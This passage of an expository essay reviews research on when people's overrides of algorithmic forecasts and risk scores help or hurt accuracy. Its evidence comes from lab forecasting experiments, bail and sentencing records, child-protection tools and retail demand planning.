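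For other gaps in the data, a description of the training data would be more useful than a list of variables. The loan officer whose applicant lives from gig work might see income on the list and conclude that the model had taken it into account. Only the description would show that few people in the training data had this kind of income.

Even with feature transparency, people can still average their own estimates with the algorithm's. In their third experiment, Balakrishnan and colleagues tried to get participants to stop weighting advice and use only their private information to decide how far to depart from the algorithm. Error fell by 34%. A 17% fall would undo a 20% increase in error, and a 38% fall would undo a 61% increase, so if the experiments are comparable, the third remedy removes most or all of the added error.

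*Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* gives a theoretical reason to ask people only about their private information. Suppose that private facts typically move demand by 20 units in either direction. The planner can judge that effect to within about 10 units, but misreads the sales history by about 20. If the planner reports only the effect, a model that weights the answer optimally has a typical error of about 9 units. If the planner reports a complete forecast, it includes the misreading, so the model has to discount the whole answer, even the useful part, and its typical error is about 15 units.

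The paper proves that the narrower question is better because of random human error. Its advantage grows as people handle public facts more erratically and shrinks as they handle private ones more erratically. It has no advantage with a perfectly consistent forecaster, presumably because the model can learn that person's misreadings and subtract them. Controlled experiments with students and online workers supported these predictions.

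The narrower question works only if people can separate what they know from what the model knows. A planner can estimate the effect of a promotion, but a planner who feels that 100 is too low may not be able to say which facts led to that feeling. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight and ignored the overlap between those predictions and their own readings. In their abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023), they conclude that unless radiologists stop making these mistakes, cases should go either to a person or to the AI, and rarely to both.

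### Adjustment as the price of acceptance

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey tested whether people are more willing to use a model if they can change its output. In three of their four experiments, participants made 20 forecasts for money. Most participants predicted the percentile ranks of real American high-school students on a standardised maths test, using nine facts about each student. They learned that a statistical model used the same nine facts and was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. In one experiment, participants instead ranked US states by number of airline passengers. Before starting, participants chose between relying on the model and relying entirely on themselves. The researchers randomly varied how much those who chose the model could change its forecasts.

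| Task | No changes allowed | Small change to every forecast allowed | Any change to 10 of the 20 forecasts allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths scores, 288 people in a laboratory | 32% chose the model | 76% (up to 10 percentiles) | 73% |
| Airline passengers, 1,040 online workers | 47% | 75% (up to 5 ranks) | 77% |
| Maths scores, 816 online workers | 47% | 71% (up to 10 percentiles), 71% (up to 5), 68% (up to 2) | – |

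Allowing small changes raised uptake by more than 20 percentage points each time, and the size of the permitted change hardly mattered. Participants also changed the forecasts by less than they were allowed to. Those who could move each maths forecast by 10 percentiles moved it by about 5, and those limited to 2 moved it by 1.3, which is very small compared with the model's typical error of 17.5.

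The groups that could make small changes were also more accurate in both maths experiments, mainly because more of their members used the model. In the airline task, the improvement from small changes was not quite statistically significant, and people who could replace ten forecasts did no better than people who could change none. They moved those ten by an average of 4.2 ranks, about as much as the model's typical error of 4.3.

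The fourth experiment examined whether people would stay with a model after seeing its mistakes. For the first ten maths forecasts, some of the 818 online workers had to use the model's forecasts unchanged, some could adjust them by up to 10 percentiles, and others could use them however they liked. They then saw their average error and chose a method for ten more. Of those who had been free to adjust the model's forecasts, 30% chose to use them unchanged, compared with 12% of those who had been required to do so in the first ten.

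Only people who had used the model unchanged became less satisfied and less confident when they saw the results, even though their forecasts had been, if anything, the most accurate. Dietvorst and colleagues count the greater tolerance of error among people who adjusted the model as a benefit of adjustment, and it is one while the model forecasts better than they do. But a planner who adjusts every forecast might be equally tolerant of a model that had begun to fail, like the one that classified heart sounds in Schlicker's experiment.

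### Weighing uptake against accuracy

The trade can be put as an inequality. Let p be the share of people who use the model when they cannot change it, and q the share who use it when they can. Let M be the average error of the unchanged model, A the average error after people adjust it, and H the average error of people who rely on themselves. The right to adjust makes forecasts more accurate overall if

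q(H − A) > p(H − M).

In the second round of the fourth experiment, average errors were 18.2 percentiles for people who chose the unchanged model, 17.9 for those who chose limited adjustment, 20.3 for those who chose free adjustment and 24.5 for those who relied on themselves. Uptake in the other online maths experiment was 47% without adjustment and about 70% with it. On these rough figures, the right side of the inequality is 3.0. The left side is 4.6 with limited adjustment, so forecasts improve by about 1.7 percentiles on average. With free adjustment, the left side is also 3.0, even assuming equally high uptake, because the accuracy gained by the extra people who use the model almost exactly offsets the accuracy its other users lose by changing its forecasts too much.

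This calculation is rough because it combines two experiments and because people chose their own methods, so careful people may have chosen differently from careless ones. But the researchers randomly assigned whether people were offered limited or free adjustment in the second round, and those offered limited adjustment made smaller errors.

A limit works well here because participants had no private information, so most large changes were mistakes. It would work badly for the product on promotion, where a planner who could move the forecast by only 10 units would have to leave an error of 30. Dietvorst and colleagues cite evidence that large adjustments by working forecasters help while small ones don't, and suggest that such people might do better with unlimited changes to a few forecasts. An organisation would therefore want to know how often its reviewers have private information before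 choosing a limit. Dietvorst and colleagues also note that they tested no limit below 2 percentiles and no model much worse than the ones they used, and that research with professional forecasters would be especially informative.

*Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) reports a less favourable result from the same maths task and model. Its 292 participants, just over half of them students at ETH Zurich, chose between estimates from the model and estimates from another person. The researchers selected human estimates within 2 percentiles of the model's and told participants that both sources were equally accurate on average. In one group, the estimate from the chosen source became the participant's answer. In the other, that estimate was already filled in, and the participant could change it by any amount.

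Participants who could not change the algorithm's estimates chose the algorithm 66% of the time, compared with about 73% for those who could. But the average error was also higher in the group that could make changes, at 18.0 percentiles compared with 17.4, and that group was more confident in its answers, at 48 out of 100 compared with 41. Its participants changed 63% of the estimates although they knew that the model used only the facts in front of them, so knowing which variables a model uses evidently does not stop people from adjusting its estimates when they have nothing to add.

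Participants changed 60% of the estimates that were wrong by at least 26 percentiles and 64% of the rest, and when they changed a badly wrong estimate, they moved it less. Sele and Chugunova conclude that people fail to serve as an "emergency brake". This is rather harsh, because the participants had no way to tell which estimates were badly wrong. If a student's profile suggests a middling score but the student does brilliantly, the model makes a large error that nothing in the profile reveals. The result provides little evidence about reviewers who know something the profile leaves out, such as that the student has had a private tutor.

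The experiment shows that the right to adjust can both raise uptake and lower accuracy, but it can't show which effect matters more. The two sources were equally accurate by design, so choosing the algorithm more often could not improve anyone's forecasts. By the inequality, if uptake rose from 66% to 73% and the average error from 17.4 to 18.0, allowing adjustments would reduce overall error only if people who refused the model had average errors above about 24 percentiles. The online workers who relied on themselves in Dietvorst's fourth experiment averaged 24.5, so the gain would be tiny.

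The effect on uptake was probably smaller than in Dietvorst's experiments because the alternative to the algorithm was different. Dietvorst's participants would otherwise have made their own estimates, so being able to adjust the model's gave them back some of the control they would lose by using it. Sele and Chugunova's participants chose between an algorithm's estimate and another person's, and those who could adjust one could also adjust the other.

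People may also want more than accuracy from human oversight. The Zurich participants were asked how often a human should monitor algorithms that make important decisions, on a scale from 0 (never) to 100 (always). Their average answer was 75, and over 30% answered 100. Sele and Chugunova point out that these participants may not have known that adjustment reduced accuracy, or may have thought the loss worth accepting.

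### When people prefer the algorithm

People often don't resist algorithms, though the argument for making concessions to win their acceptance assumes they would. The Zurich participants chose the algorithm two-thirds of the time even when they had to hand over the decision completely. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports six experiments in which members of the public gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. They did so when making numerical estimates about an image and when forecasting the popularity of songs and romantic attraction, where one might expect people to distrust a formula.

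Logg and colleagues also found that this preference weakened when the alternative to the algorithm was the participant's own estimate. This helps reconcile their results with Dietvorst's, since many people will rely on an algorithm's estimate over a stranger's but still prefer their own. Seeing the algorithm make mistakes matters too. Sele and Chugunova note that in Dietvorst's 2015 work, people who had not seen how the algorithm performed were either indifferent to it or preferred it.

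When the Zurich participants changed an estimate, they moved another person's estimate about 0.9 percentiles more than the algorithm's, although the two estimates were almost identical. The difference is small, like the effect of the AI label on the Greek teachers' grades, but it means people who readily accept a model's estimates may also correct them slightly less.

There may also be easier ways to get people to accept a model's decisions than letting them adjust those decisions. *Worse Than Human?* (2022), a law journal article, examines whether consumers would rather have a person or an algorithm make a decision. People often preferred the algorithm, and their choices depended more on what each option would cost or give them than on which was more accurate. They also tended to stay with the default option. A bank that wanted customers to accept automated decisions might therefore do more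 by making the decisions quicker or cheaper than by letting customers change them.

Professional forecasters were the exception in the experiments by Logg and colleagues. They gave algorithmic advice less weight than the public did, and their accuracy suffered. They may have overrated their own skill, but naive advice weighting could also explain the result. People whose jobs often give them facts that the software lacks have good reason to discount its forecasts at work. If they give algorithmic advice the same weight in an experiment that supplies no such facts, they will appear averse to algorithms.

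## Court and child-protection records

Unlike the professionals in the forecasting experiments, bail judges and child-protection staff sometimes have inside knowledge, and their mistakes cause real harm. But their files contain no planted errors for researchers to count, and the records often omit the outcome that would show whether a decision was right.

Bail records have selective labels, meaning that they show outcomes only for defendants who were released. A new arrest soon reveals a mistaken release, but nobody can show that a particular detention was unnecessary. A simple count of visible failures would therefore make overrides look faultless when a judge detained someone the model had recommended for release.

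### Comparing judges who receive similar cases

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (*Review of Economic Studies*, 2025), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found a way to score bail judges despite these selective labels. The detailed figures here come from the 2023 working paper. They studied 37,855 cases heard by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The city's algorithm adds up points for facts such as age and past convictions, and recommends detention for about the riskiest 16% of cases.

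Judges overrode 18% of the algorithm's recommendations. They released 54% of the defendants it recommended detaining and detained 12% of those it recommended releasing.

Some of those overrides reflect leniency or severity rather than a different view of who is risky. To set that aside, Angelova and colleagues compare each judge with an algorithm that releases the same share of defendants. If a judge releases 80%, the algorithm releases the 80% with the lowest risk scores. The measure is

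ΔM = M(judge) − M(algorithm),

where M is the share of released defendants who miss a court date or are under arrest again before their case ends. A positive ΔM means that the judge let out riskier people than the algorithm would have.

The court's records supply M(judge) but not M(algorithm), because judges detained some of the people the algorithm would have released. The solution relies on how the court assigns cases. Judges work in rotating shifts, so defendants who arrive in the same period are assigned to judges almost at random. Each judge therefore sees a similar mix of defendants, but some judges release more of them than others.

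In an invented example, a group contains the 80% of defendants with the lowest scores. Judges who release 80% of this group see misconduct from 12% of those they release, and judges who release 90% of it see 13%. A straight line through these two points reaches 14% at a release rate of 100%, which estimates the misconduct rate if the whole group were released. The algorithm would release this whole group, and no one else, at an overall release rate of 80%. A judge who releases 80% of all defendants and has a misconduct rate of 16% is therefore 2 points worse than the algorithm.

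Angelova and colleagues repeat this calculation for score cutoffs that correspond to release rates from just under 70% to 100%, which gives them a comparison for every judge. They then adjust for chance, since a judge with few cases can look skilled or unskilled by luck.

The result depends mostly on random assignment. Without it, the researchers could conclude only that between 0% and 98% of judges did worse than the algorithm, depending on whether all or none of the detained defendants would have offended. The weak point is the straight line, which has to extend beyond the judges' actual release rates, though seldom far, because some judges release nearly everyone with a low score. When the researchers extended it only to the most lenient judge's release rate and used bounds for the remaining defendants, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

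### Most judges did worse than the algorithm

In the main analysis, 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm. At the judges' own release rates, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the algorithm, an increase of about 15%. Angelova and colleagues estimate that automating the decisions at those release rates would prevent about 300 offences or missed court dates a year.

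They also estimate that 69% of judges would have done better by choosing at random whom to release. This result is more startling but less certain, since its standard error is 14 points and the true share could be little more than 40%.

The comparison with chance depends on an estimate that the misconduct rate would have been 14.7% if judges had released everyone, which is lower than the 15.9% rate among the defendants they did release. Since judges released 83% of defendants, these figures imply a rate of about 9% among the people they detained, who would then have been safer to release than the people they let out. But the margin of error on the 14.7% also allows a rate of around 20% among the detained, which would mean that judges had some ability to identify the riskier people.

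The law in this city allows judges to consider only total misconduct, but a judge might still worry more about violence than about missed hearings. To account for this, Angelova and colleagues repeated the analysis with violent offences alone, and again with each offence weighted by its cost to society. In the weighted analysis, 91% of judges performed worse than the algorithm.

The judges also had less private information than one might expect. They generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which was held by video, usually lasted under five minutes and seldom included questions to the defendant. They would rarely learn that a defendant had family in the room. The report contained some facts that the algorithm did not use, such as homelessness or a pretrial officer's warning that the defendant might threaten a witness. The result applies to judges who decide from written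 reports, and courts that question defendants properly might do better.

### What set the better judges apart

The remaining 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. More accurate judges also tended to have smaller gaps between the release rates of white and non-white defendants who posed the same risk. Performance in the first half of a judge's cases predicted performance in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64 after adjustment for noise, so the judges' success was not just luck.

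To study what these judges did differently, Angelova and colleagues had to define "better" more loosely. They compared judges who were at least 90% likely to be worse than the algorithm with all the others. Relative to the algorithm, the first group raised misconduct by 3.5 points and the second lowered it by 1.5 points.

The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and for defendants with similar records. They also did not differ significantly in experience, political affiliation or legal training. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group, but this result was barely significant and was the only significant one among the many characteristics tested.

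The difference seems to lie in how the judges used private information. The researchers built models that predicted each group's decisions from the facts the algorithm also had. If each group had followed its own model, the two would have had nearly identical misconduct rates. What the judges added case by case improved on the model's results in the better group and worsened them in the other.

Some of the information the judges added appears in the reports. The worse judges were more reluctant to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact predicted misconduct well. They were also more willing to release people whose reports listed aggravating factors, even though those factors did predict misconduct. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the better ones gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, and less to race.

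The worse judges also reacted to irrelevant events. After they heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, their release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. The better judges' release rate barely changed. Across all judges, the drop was 10 points for non-white defendants and under 1 point for white ones.

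The better judges also set different conditions for release. They were less likely to set money bail, a sum that defendants must pay to leave jail, and more likely to impose supervision or conditions relating to drugs and alcohol. Those requirements may themselves prevent misconduct, so better prediction may not account for all of the judges' advantage. ΔM cannot separate the effect of the requirements from skill in choosing whom to release.

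### Recommendations as cover

Judges' reasons for following a recommendation matter as much as how often they follow it. In Kentucky, judges could already see whether an algorithm rated a defendant low, moderate or high risk. In June 2011, the state began recommending against money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants. The algorithm still calculated risk the same way, so the change created a natural experiment on the effect of the recommendation itself.

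Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared these defendants' outcomes with those of high-risk defendants, who received no such recommendation. Lenient decisions rose by about 50% for the low-risk and moderate-risk groups. Part of this rise may have occurred because the new policy also required judges to look at the risk level. Albright estimates that they had previously used it in only about 80% of cases. After accounting for this, she estimates that the recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases, just below the high-risk line. The November 2024 version of her paper gave a figure of 40%.

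A recommendation that follows automatically from a risk level gives the judge no new information about the defendant. Albright suggests that it reduces the judge's share of the blame, because if someone commits a crime after a recommended release, part of the blame falls on whoever designed the recommendation. In this setting, the personal penalty in McLaughlin and Spiess's model would have pushed judges towards leniency.

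Her results are consistent with that explanation but do not rule out two others. Judges may have read the policy as a signal of how much risk the state would accept, or they may have followed it to save time. Lenient bail rose by about 15 percentage points even in minor cases with no risk factors, where the risk level could hardly have surprised anyone. Any of the three explanations would predict that rise.

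Elections can create the same pressure. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote, then returned to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct hardly changed during that period. Judges could evidently follow the algorithm more closely when it suited them, but doing so didn't make them noticeably more accurate.

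### When judges have other aims

In sentencing, unlike in bail decisions, judges may properly consider more than risk. In the early 2000s, Virginia began giving judges risk scores for people convicted of nonviolent felonies, with a recommendation to keep low scorers out of jail or prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found no detectable improvement in public safety or reduction in imprisonment.

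Judges used the scores. According to the 2019 working paper, defendants who scored just low enough to be recommended for a sentence without jail or prison were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated than those who scored just above the cutoff, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. But judges followed fewer than half of these recommendations, and their use of the scores seemed to decline over time.

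In many of the departures, judges were more lenient toward young defendants than the tool's scores suggested. The tool gave young people high scores because they reoffend more, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for mercy because they consider the young less blameworthy. The tool's introduction raised young defendants' chance of imprisonment by 4 percentage points relative to older ones. Stevenson and Doleac calculate that it would have risen by 15 points if judges had fully complied with the tool.

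Many of these overrides would count as errors if scored against reoffending alone, just as the retail forecasters in Fildes and Goodwin's study looked bad when scored against sales. In the published version, Stevenson and Doleac estimate that strict adherence would have reduced imprisonment overall but lengthened young people's sentences. Court records cannot show whether that would be an improvement, because the answer depends on the purpose of sentencing.

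They suggest that bail judges may also be lenient with young defendants without saying so, in which case studies of bail would overstate how badly judges predict. Angelova and colleagues partly address this by repeating their analysis separately for defendants of different ages, races, education levels and charges. In every group, at least 74% of judges did worse than the algorithm.

Assamidanov and Powell (2023), in *Striking a Balance*, used the random assignment of parole officers and found that reoffending fell when officers raised someone's supervision above the recommended level. The officers may have recognised people who needed it. But closer supervision could also reduce reoffending for almost anyone, in which case officers would get the same result without knowing who needed it.

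### Wrong scores at a child-abuse hotline

The most encouraging field evidence comes from a computer fault at the child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Hotline staff take about 15,000 calls a year, according to *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021), and cannot investigate them all. Since August 2016, a tool has given most cases a score from 1 to 20, based on the chance that the agency will later remove a child from home or receive another call about the family. It labels the highest-scoring cases "mandatory" investigations, but staff can still decline to investigate if a supervisor agrees.

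For part of the period that followed, the software wrongly read some of a family's history as zero, so staff saw some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculated the scores for 11,802 calls from before and after the tool's introduction and compared them with what staff did. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right.

Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15 but should have been higher, they investigated almost 60% of cases, compared with about 30% of other cases with the same displayed scores. When the recalculated score would have made an investigation mandatory, they investigated at about the same rate regardless of the displayed score, even when it was more than 12 points too low.

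They were worse at overriding scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all cases marked mandatory, and 57% of those marked that way in error. In the middle of the scale, an inflated score made little difference to their decisions.

The staff had information that the faulty score lacked, because they heard the call, which the tool did not use, and could open the family's file, where the history was still correct. They had also done the job for years without a score, so they knew how to read the file. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether people hired after the tool was introduced would do as well. Bainbridge had the same worry about operators who never practise.

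This does not show that staff noticed the fault. Someone who ignored the score and decided from the file would also agree more with a score calculated from a correct file than with one calculated from a faulty file. But staff did not ignore the tool. They investigated 58% of cases in the mandatory range before it was introduced and 71% afterwards, with a sharp jump in the month of its introduction. They seem to have weighed the score along with the call and the file.

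The study provides less evidence about accuracy. It compares decisions with the recalculated score, which is still only a model's prediction, so it shows that staff moved towards what the tool would have recommended had it worked. In one check, when the displayed score was between 11 and 15 but too low, investigators opened a case for more than half of the families they visited, compared with 15% for other families with those scores. That suggests the staff were sending investigators to the right homes. But nobody knows what investigators would have found in the homes they did not visit, and opening a case is itself a judgement by the same agency.

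The hotline study and the bail study are compatible because staff can be good at disregarding a miscalculated score and still do worse than a correctly calculated one. De-Arteaga and colleagues tested the first at the hotline, and Angelova and colleagues tested the second in bail decisions. The hotline staff also had better information for correcting a score, because they had heard the caller, while the bail judges had mostly read a form.

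### A randomised trial in child protection

A trial in a large Colorado county avoids several of these difficulties. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, randomly assigned 4,681 children to two groups and let child-protection staff see a risk score for only one of them. The score estimated the chance that the agency would place the child in foster care within two years. It relied mainly on the family's history and did not consider the new allegation. Teams of about five people discussed each report and recorded the score in at least 73% of cases where it was available.

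The researchers followed the children through state hospital records, which cover every child whether or not an investigator visited. This avoids the problem of selective labels.

The evidence favours a benefit but is not conclusive. Children in the group with scores had 21% fewer hospital visits for injuries, though a difference that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time. A combined index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment was 0.05 standard deviations lower, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.046), but the researchers had chosen only the six measures in advance, not the way of combining them.

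Staff investigated about 30% of children in both groups. They investigated high-scoring children no more often with the tool than without it, so following the score does not explain this result. With the tool, they chose different children among those with similar scores. Investigators found injuries in about 11% of the children they visited when staff had scores, compared with 6% when they did not. Notes from the meetings suggest that teams who saw a score talked more about who lived in the household and what had changed since earlier reports. The score may have spared them from piecing together a family's history, leaving them more attention for the new allegation.

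Like the Swedish breast-screening trial, this trial tested whether people made better decisions with the tool than without it. It could not test whether they did better than the tool alone, because the law ruled out a group in which the algorithm made the decisions. Grimon and Mills estimate how such a group would have performed, using assumptions that favour the algorithm. Staff with the tool did better than this estimate for plausible values of an investigation's benefit, but the difference was not statistically significant. Their claim that the combination beats automation is plausible, given that the algorithm had no information about what the caller had alleged, but it rests on this estimate rather than on the trial itself.

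They also asked whether a rule like Allegheny's, which makes investigation the default for children with high scores, would have helped. Among children with the top score whom staff chose not to investigate, the harm index was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when staff didn't have the tool and 0.1 above when they did. Staff who could see the score had apparently already found most of the children such a rule would catch.

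Grimon and Mills describe an earlier trial of a similar tool in another agency. Teams using the tool had slightly shorter discussions, and there was some change in how often staff investigated. The pandemic disrupted the trial, and it was too small to detect effects on the children.

### Overrides and race

Critics worry that these tools carry past discrimination into new decisions, and defenders of human review hope that people will correct it. The records show that people have sometimes narrowed racial gaps and sometimes widened them.

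| Setting | Racial gap with people in charge | Gap if the tool had decided alone |
|---|---|---|
| Kentucky bail | Widened after recommendations began | Not estimated |
| Virginia sentencing | No clear change statewide, wider in the courts that used scores most | Perhaps slightly wider |
| Mid-Atlantic bail | Narrower than the algorithm's for about a third of judges | Used as the benchmark |
| Allegheny hotline | Slightly narrower after the tool arrived | Wider |
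| Colorado child protection | Narrower with the tool, but few Black children | Probably wider |

De-Arteaga and colleagues summarise an earlier paper by Albright, which found that Kentucky judges overrode low-risk and moderate-risk ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Judges in whiter counties also followed the recommendations more often. A policy meant to make bail more lenient thus helped white defendants more. In Virginia, judges were also more lenient towards defendants with high scores when those defendants were white.

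By contrast, *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) found that staff at the Allegheny hotline produced a smaller racial gap than the tool alone would have. The finding held after the county corrected the data used in the first analysis. A smaller gap doesn't prove that staff made better decisions, because they could also narrow it by investigating the wrong families in equal proportions.

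In the Colorado trial, staff working without the tool were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate a Black child with a below-average score than another child with a similar score. With the tool, the difference almost disappeared. This result is uncertain because the trial included only 170 Black children, and some of the groups in this comparison may have contained as few as 23. There is stronger evidence that the algorithm alone would have sent investigators to more Hispanic and low-income families than staff did.

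A fallback procedure can also undo a tool's effect. Allegheny County replaced a widely criticised questionnaire for allocating housing to homeless people with an algorithm whose scores were distributed similarly across racial groups. *Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing* (2024) reports that decisions moved closer to the scores, yet the racial gap in who received housing did not shrink. The researchers attribute this partly to a second questionnaire, which staff used instead of the algorithm when a person's data were too poor, and partly to differences in eligibility, such as veteran status.

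### Harms that no dataset measures

Bail studies measure misconduct by counting arrests and missed hearings. Arrests depend on where police patrol as well as on what people do, and the misconduct rate excludes people who were detained. Angelova and colleagues can estimate the earnings people lose when they are detained, but not what it is like for a child to have a parent in jail for three months.

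Grimon and Mills acknowledge that child-protection investigations can be intrusive and traumatic, and hospital records capture little of that harm. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) cites research in which families described as "at risk" faced risks from the system, including constant surveillance and arbitrary decisions. The hospital data may even look better if a mother stops taking her son to a clinic because she fears another report.

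Much maltreatment also never reaches a hotline or a hospital, so a decision not to intervene can look correct in the data even when the child was being maltreated. The records seldom contain a usable reason for an override. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* also describes hotline staff who received so little information about the Allegheny tool that they made a game of guessing how it worked. A log of their decisions would show when they departed from the score, but not whether they did so because they had spotted an error, felt sorry for a family or were testing a guess about the tool.

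## Business records of forecasts, stock and prices

Selective labels are much less of a problem in demand forecasting than in bail decisions. A manufacturer knows within weeks how many units it sold, and can compare that figure with both the software's forecast and the planner's adjusted one, whichever it acted on. However, sales understate demand when shops run out of stock.

Choices about stock and prices are harder to evaluate than forecasts, because nobody sees how well a dropped part would have sold if the shop had kept it, or how many boots would have sold at a different price. A few companies have addressed this with experiments. Their managers override the software as usual, but the company applies the overrides only to some shops or products, chosen at random. The difference in profit between the two groups shows what the overrides were worth. Courts could hardly run such an experiment,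 because they would have to ignore some judges' decisions at random.

### Forecast value added

Companies often score adjustments by "forecast value added", which is the error of the forecast before the change minus the error after it. A positive figure means the change helped. *Phorecaster365* (2026), a design for a system that forecasts drug sales, requires both errors to cover the same products over the same period.

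The planner who raised a forecast from 600 units to 650 for a promotion might have one good month and one bad one.

| Sales | Error before the change | Error after the change | Value added, units | Value added, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 660 | 60 (9.1%) | 10 (1.5%) | +50 | +7.6 |
| 580 | 20 (3.4%) | 70 (12.1%) | −50 | −8.6 |

Over the two months, the planner's adjustments left the error in units unchanged and raised the average percentage error by half a point. The same error in units is a larger percentage when sales are low, which puts planners who adjust upwards at a disadvantage. Comparing planners is also risky because, as *Phorecaster365* notes, a company may give some reviewers harder cases than others, so a low score need not mean poor judgement.

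### Demand planners' adjustments

In a 2009 study of more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies, Fildes and colleagues found that manual adjustments improved accuracy on average at three of them. The exception was a retailer whose forecasters were often choosing stock levels rather than predicting sales.

According to Fildes and Goodwin, adjustments at the other three companies cut the average percentage error by 3.6 points. That is a modest improvement for a great deal of work. The food manufacturer's staff changed 91% of their software's forecasts, and the pharmaceutical company held 17 review meetings a month, which took about 80 hours of managers' time.

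Large adjustments tended to help more, while small ones often did harm. Fildes and Goodwin suggest that planners make large changes only when they have good information, because senior managers will notice if one goes wrong. Many of the small changes seemed meant to show that the forecaster was still doing the job. A consultant told them that people in review meetings change more of the forecasts that come up early, then approve the rest with little scrutiny as they tire. Fear of blame does only harm in McLaughlin and Spiess's model, but it seems useful here because it discourages large changes based on little evidence.

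Upward adjustments did much worse than downward ones. At the three companies, more than a third of the upward adjustments were in the wrong direction. Fildes and Goodwin calculate that if these companies had allowed only downward adjustments, the average error would have fallen by more than 20 points instead of 3.6. The percentage measure probably exaggerates this benefit, but downward adjustments also did better on the median error, which a few extreme products cannot distort.

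Fildes and Goodwin blame optimism, which colleagues in sales and marketing encourage. Another possible cause is that planners fear running out of stock more than having too much. In *Service-level anchoring in demand forecasting*, Fahimnia, Tan and Tahirov (2024) cite a survey in which 64% of forecasters thought that forecasting too low cost more than forecasting too high. They also ran a laboratory experiment with 313 people, most of them experienced forecasters. Participants tended to forecast too high during promotions when the target for keeping products in stock was high, although such a target should affect only how much to order. Better evidence about past promotions might correct optimism, but planners who are guarding against shortages need a separate place to record the safety margin.

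*Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025), a larger analysis with less favourable results, pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. It found that adjustment typically improved the forecasts for only just over half of the products, though results varied widely between datasets. Downward changes, particularly large ones, usually helped, while upward changes were again more likely to hurt.

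The same analysis found only weak evidence that planners made good use of information the software lacked. They seemed to respond to irrelevant cues instead. In *Judgmental adjustments of computer-based forecasts*, a talk on the same data, Fildes and Goodwin (2024) mention a large error in the previous forecast as one thing that prompts a change, but the software has that information too. Their 2025 analysis also found that a statistical correction for bias made the adjusted forecasts more accurate, so some of the planners' errors were regular enough for a formula to remove.

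Some of the older improvements from planners' changes may also reflect poor software settings. In the four-company study, staff sometimes fitted their statistical methods to only six months of sales, so a planner who remembered the previous winter had an advantage over the software that better use of the data would have removed. Better software leaves planners fewer errors to correct. KLU's *Trust the machine! Enhancing the cooperation of humans and AI* describes an analysis of 30 million forecasts from an AI provider and a large European grocer, in which planners' changes did not improve accuracy on average.

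In *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?*, McKinley, Brau and colleagues (2026) studied about 575,000 observations from a multinational retailer as it replaced a traditional forecasting model with an AI system, and ran two laboratory experiments. People made smaller adjustments as the forecasts improved. They also reacted more strongly to errors when they believed the forecasts came from AI, even when the two systems performed identically.

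By contrast, the Greek teachers who reviewed a harsh grade corrected it less when it came from an "algorithm". One difference is that the planners could see the system's past errors, while each teacher saw a single grade. McKinley and colleagues think people are more disappointed when AI fails because they expect more of it. That disappointment could only affect people who have seen it fail.

### Which car parts to stock

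Companies care about forecast accuracy mainly because it affects profit, and two experiments with sellers of vehicle parts measured profit directly. The earlier one, *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020), studied a retailer whose software picked out slow-selling parts that its shops should drop. The retailer's buyers rejected more than half of these suggestions.

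George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) describes a 12-month trial covering more than 30,000 products. A company followed its buyers' overrides in some shops and ignored them in others, chosen at random. The shops where it followed the overrides made 5.77% less profit than the others.

Overrides raised profit by more than 23% for parts in their growth stage (those new to the market), but lowered it for mature and declining parts, which made up most of the range.

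The software had little sales history for new parts, but the buyers could ask suppliers. During a car's warranty period, dealers do most of the repairs and order parts directly from the manufacturers, so the manufacturers learn which parts are failing before an outside retailer does. Interviews confirmed that buyers and suppliers often talk.

This is a plausible case of private information, but the experiment doesn't prove it. Every override in this account kept a part that the software would have dropped. A new part may sell slowly at first because most of the cars that use it are still under warranty. A buyer who kept every new part, without speaking to anyone, might have done just as well.

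Buyers also face pressures unrelated to accuracy. FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance*, an article by four accounting researchers, describes managers at a car-parts retailer who overrode 48% of a model's stocking recommendations in one product category. The researchers judged that 38% of all decisions were probably needless overrides, and that in another 10% the managers didn't override the model when doing so could have helped.

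These shares imply that the model was right about 80% of the time. The managers changed roughly half of its wrong recommendations and nearly half of its right ones, a ratio of about 1. With a model this accurate, the ratio must be 4 for overrides to correct as many recommendations as they spoil. Some shops belonged to independent owners, who worried about cash and suspected the model was a sales ploy. In those shops, 37% of overrides reduced the stock, compared with 7% in the company's own shops. The researchers found that these reductions made the decisions worse, since many of the missing parts would probably have sold.

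### Changing the forecast instead of the decision

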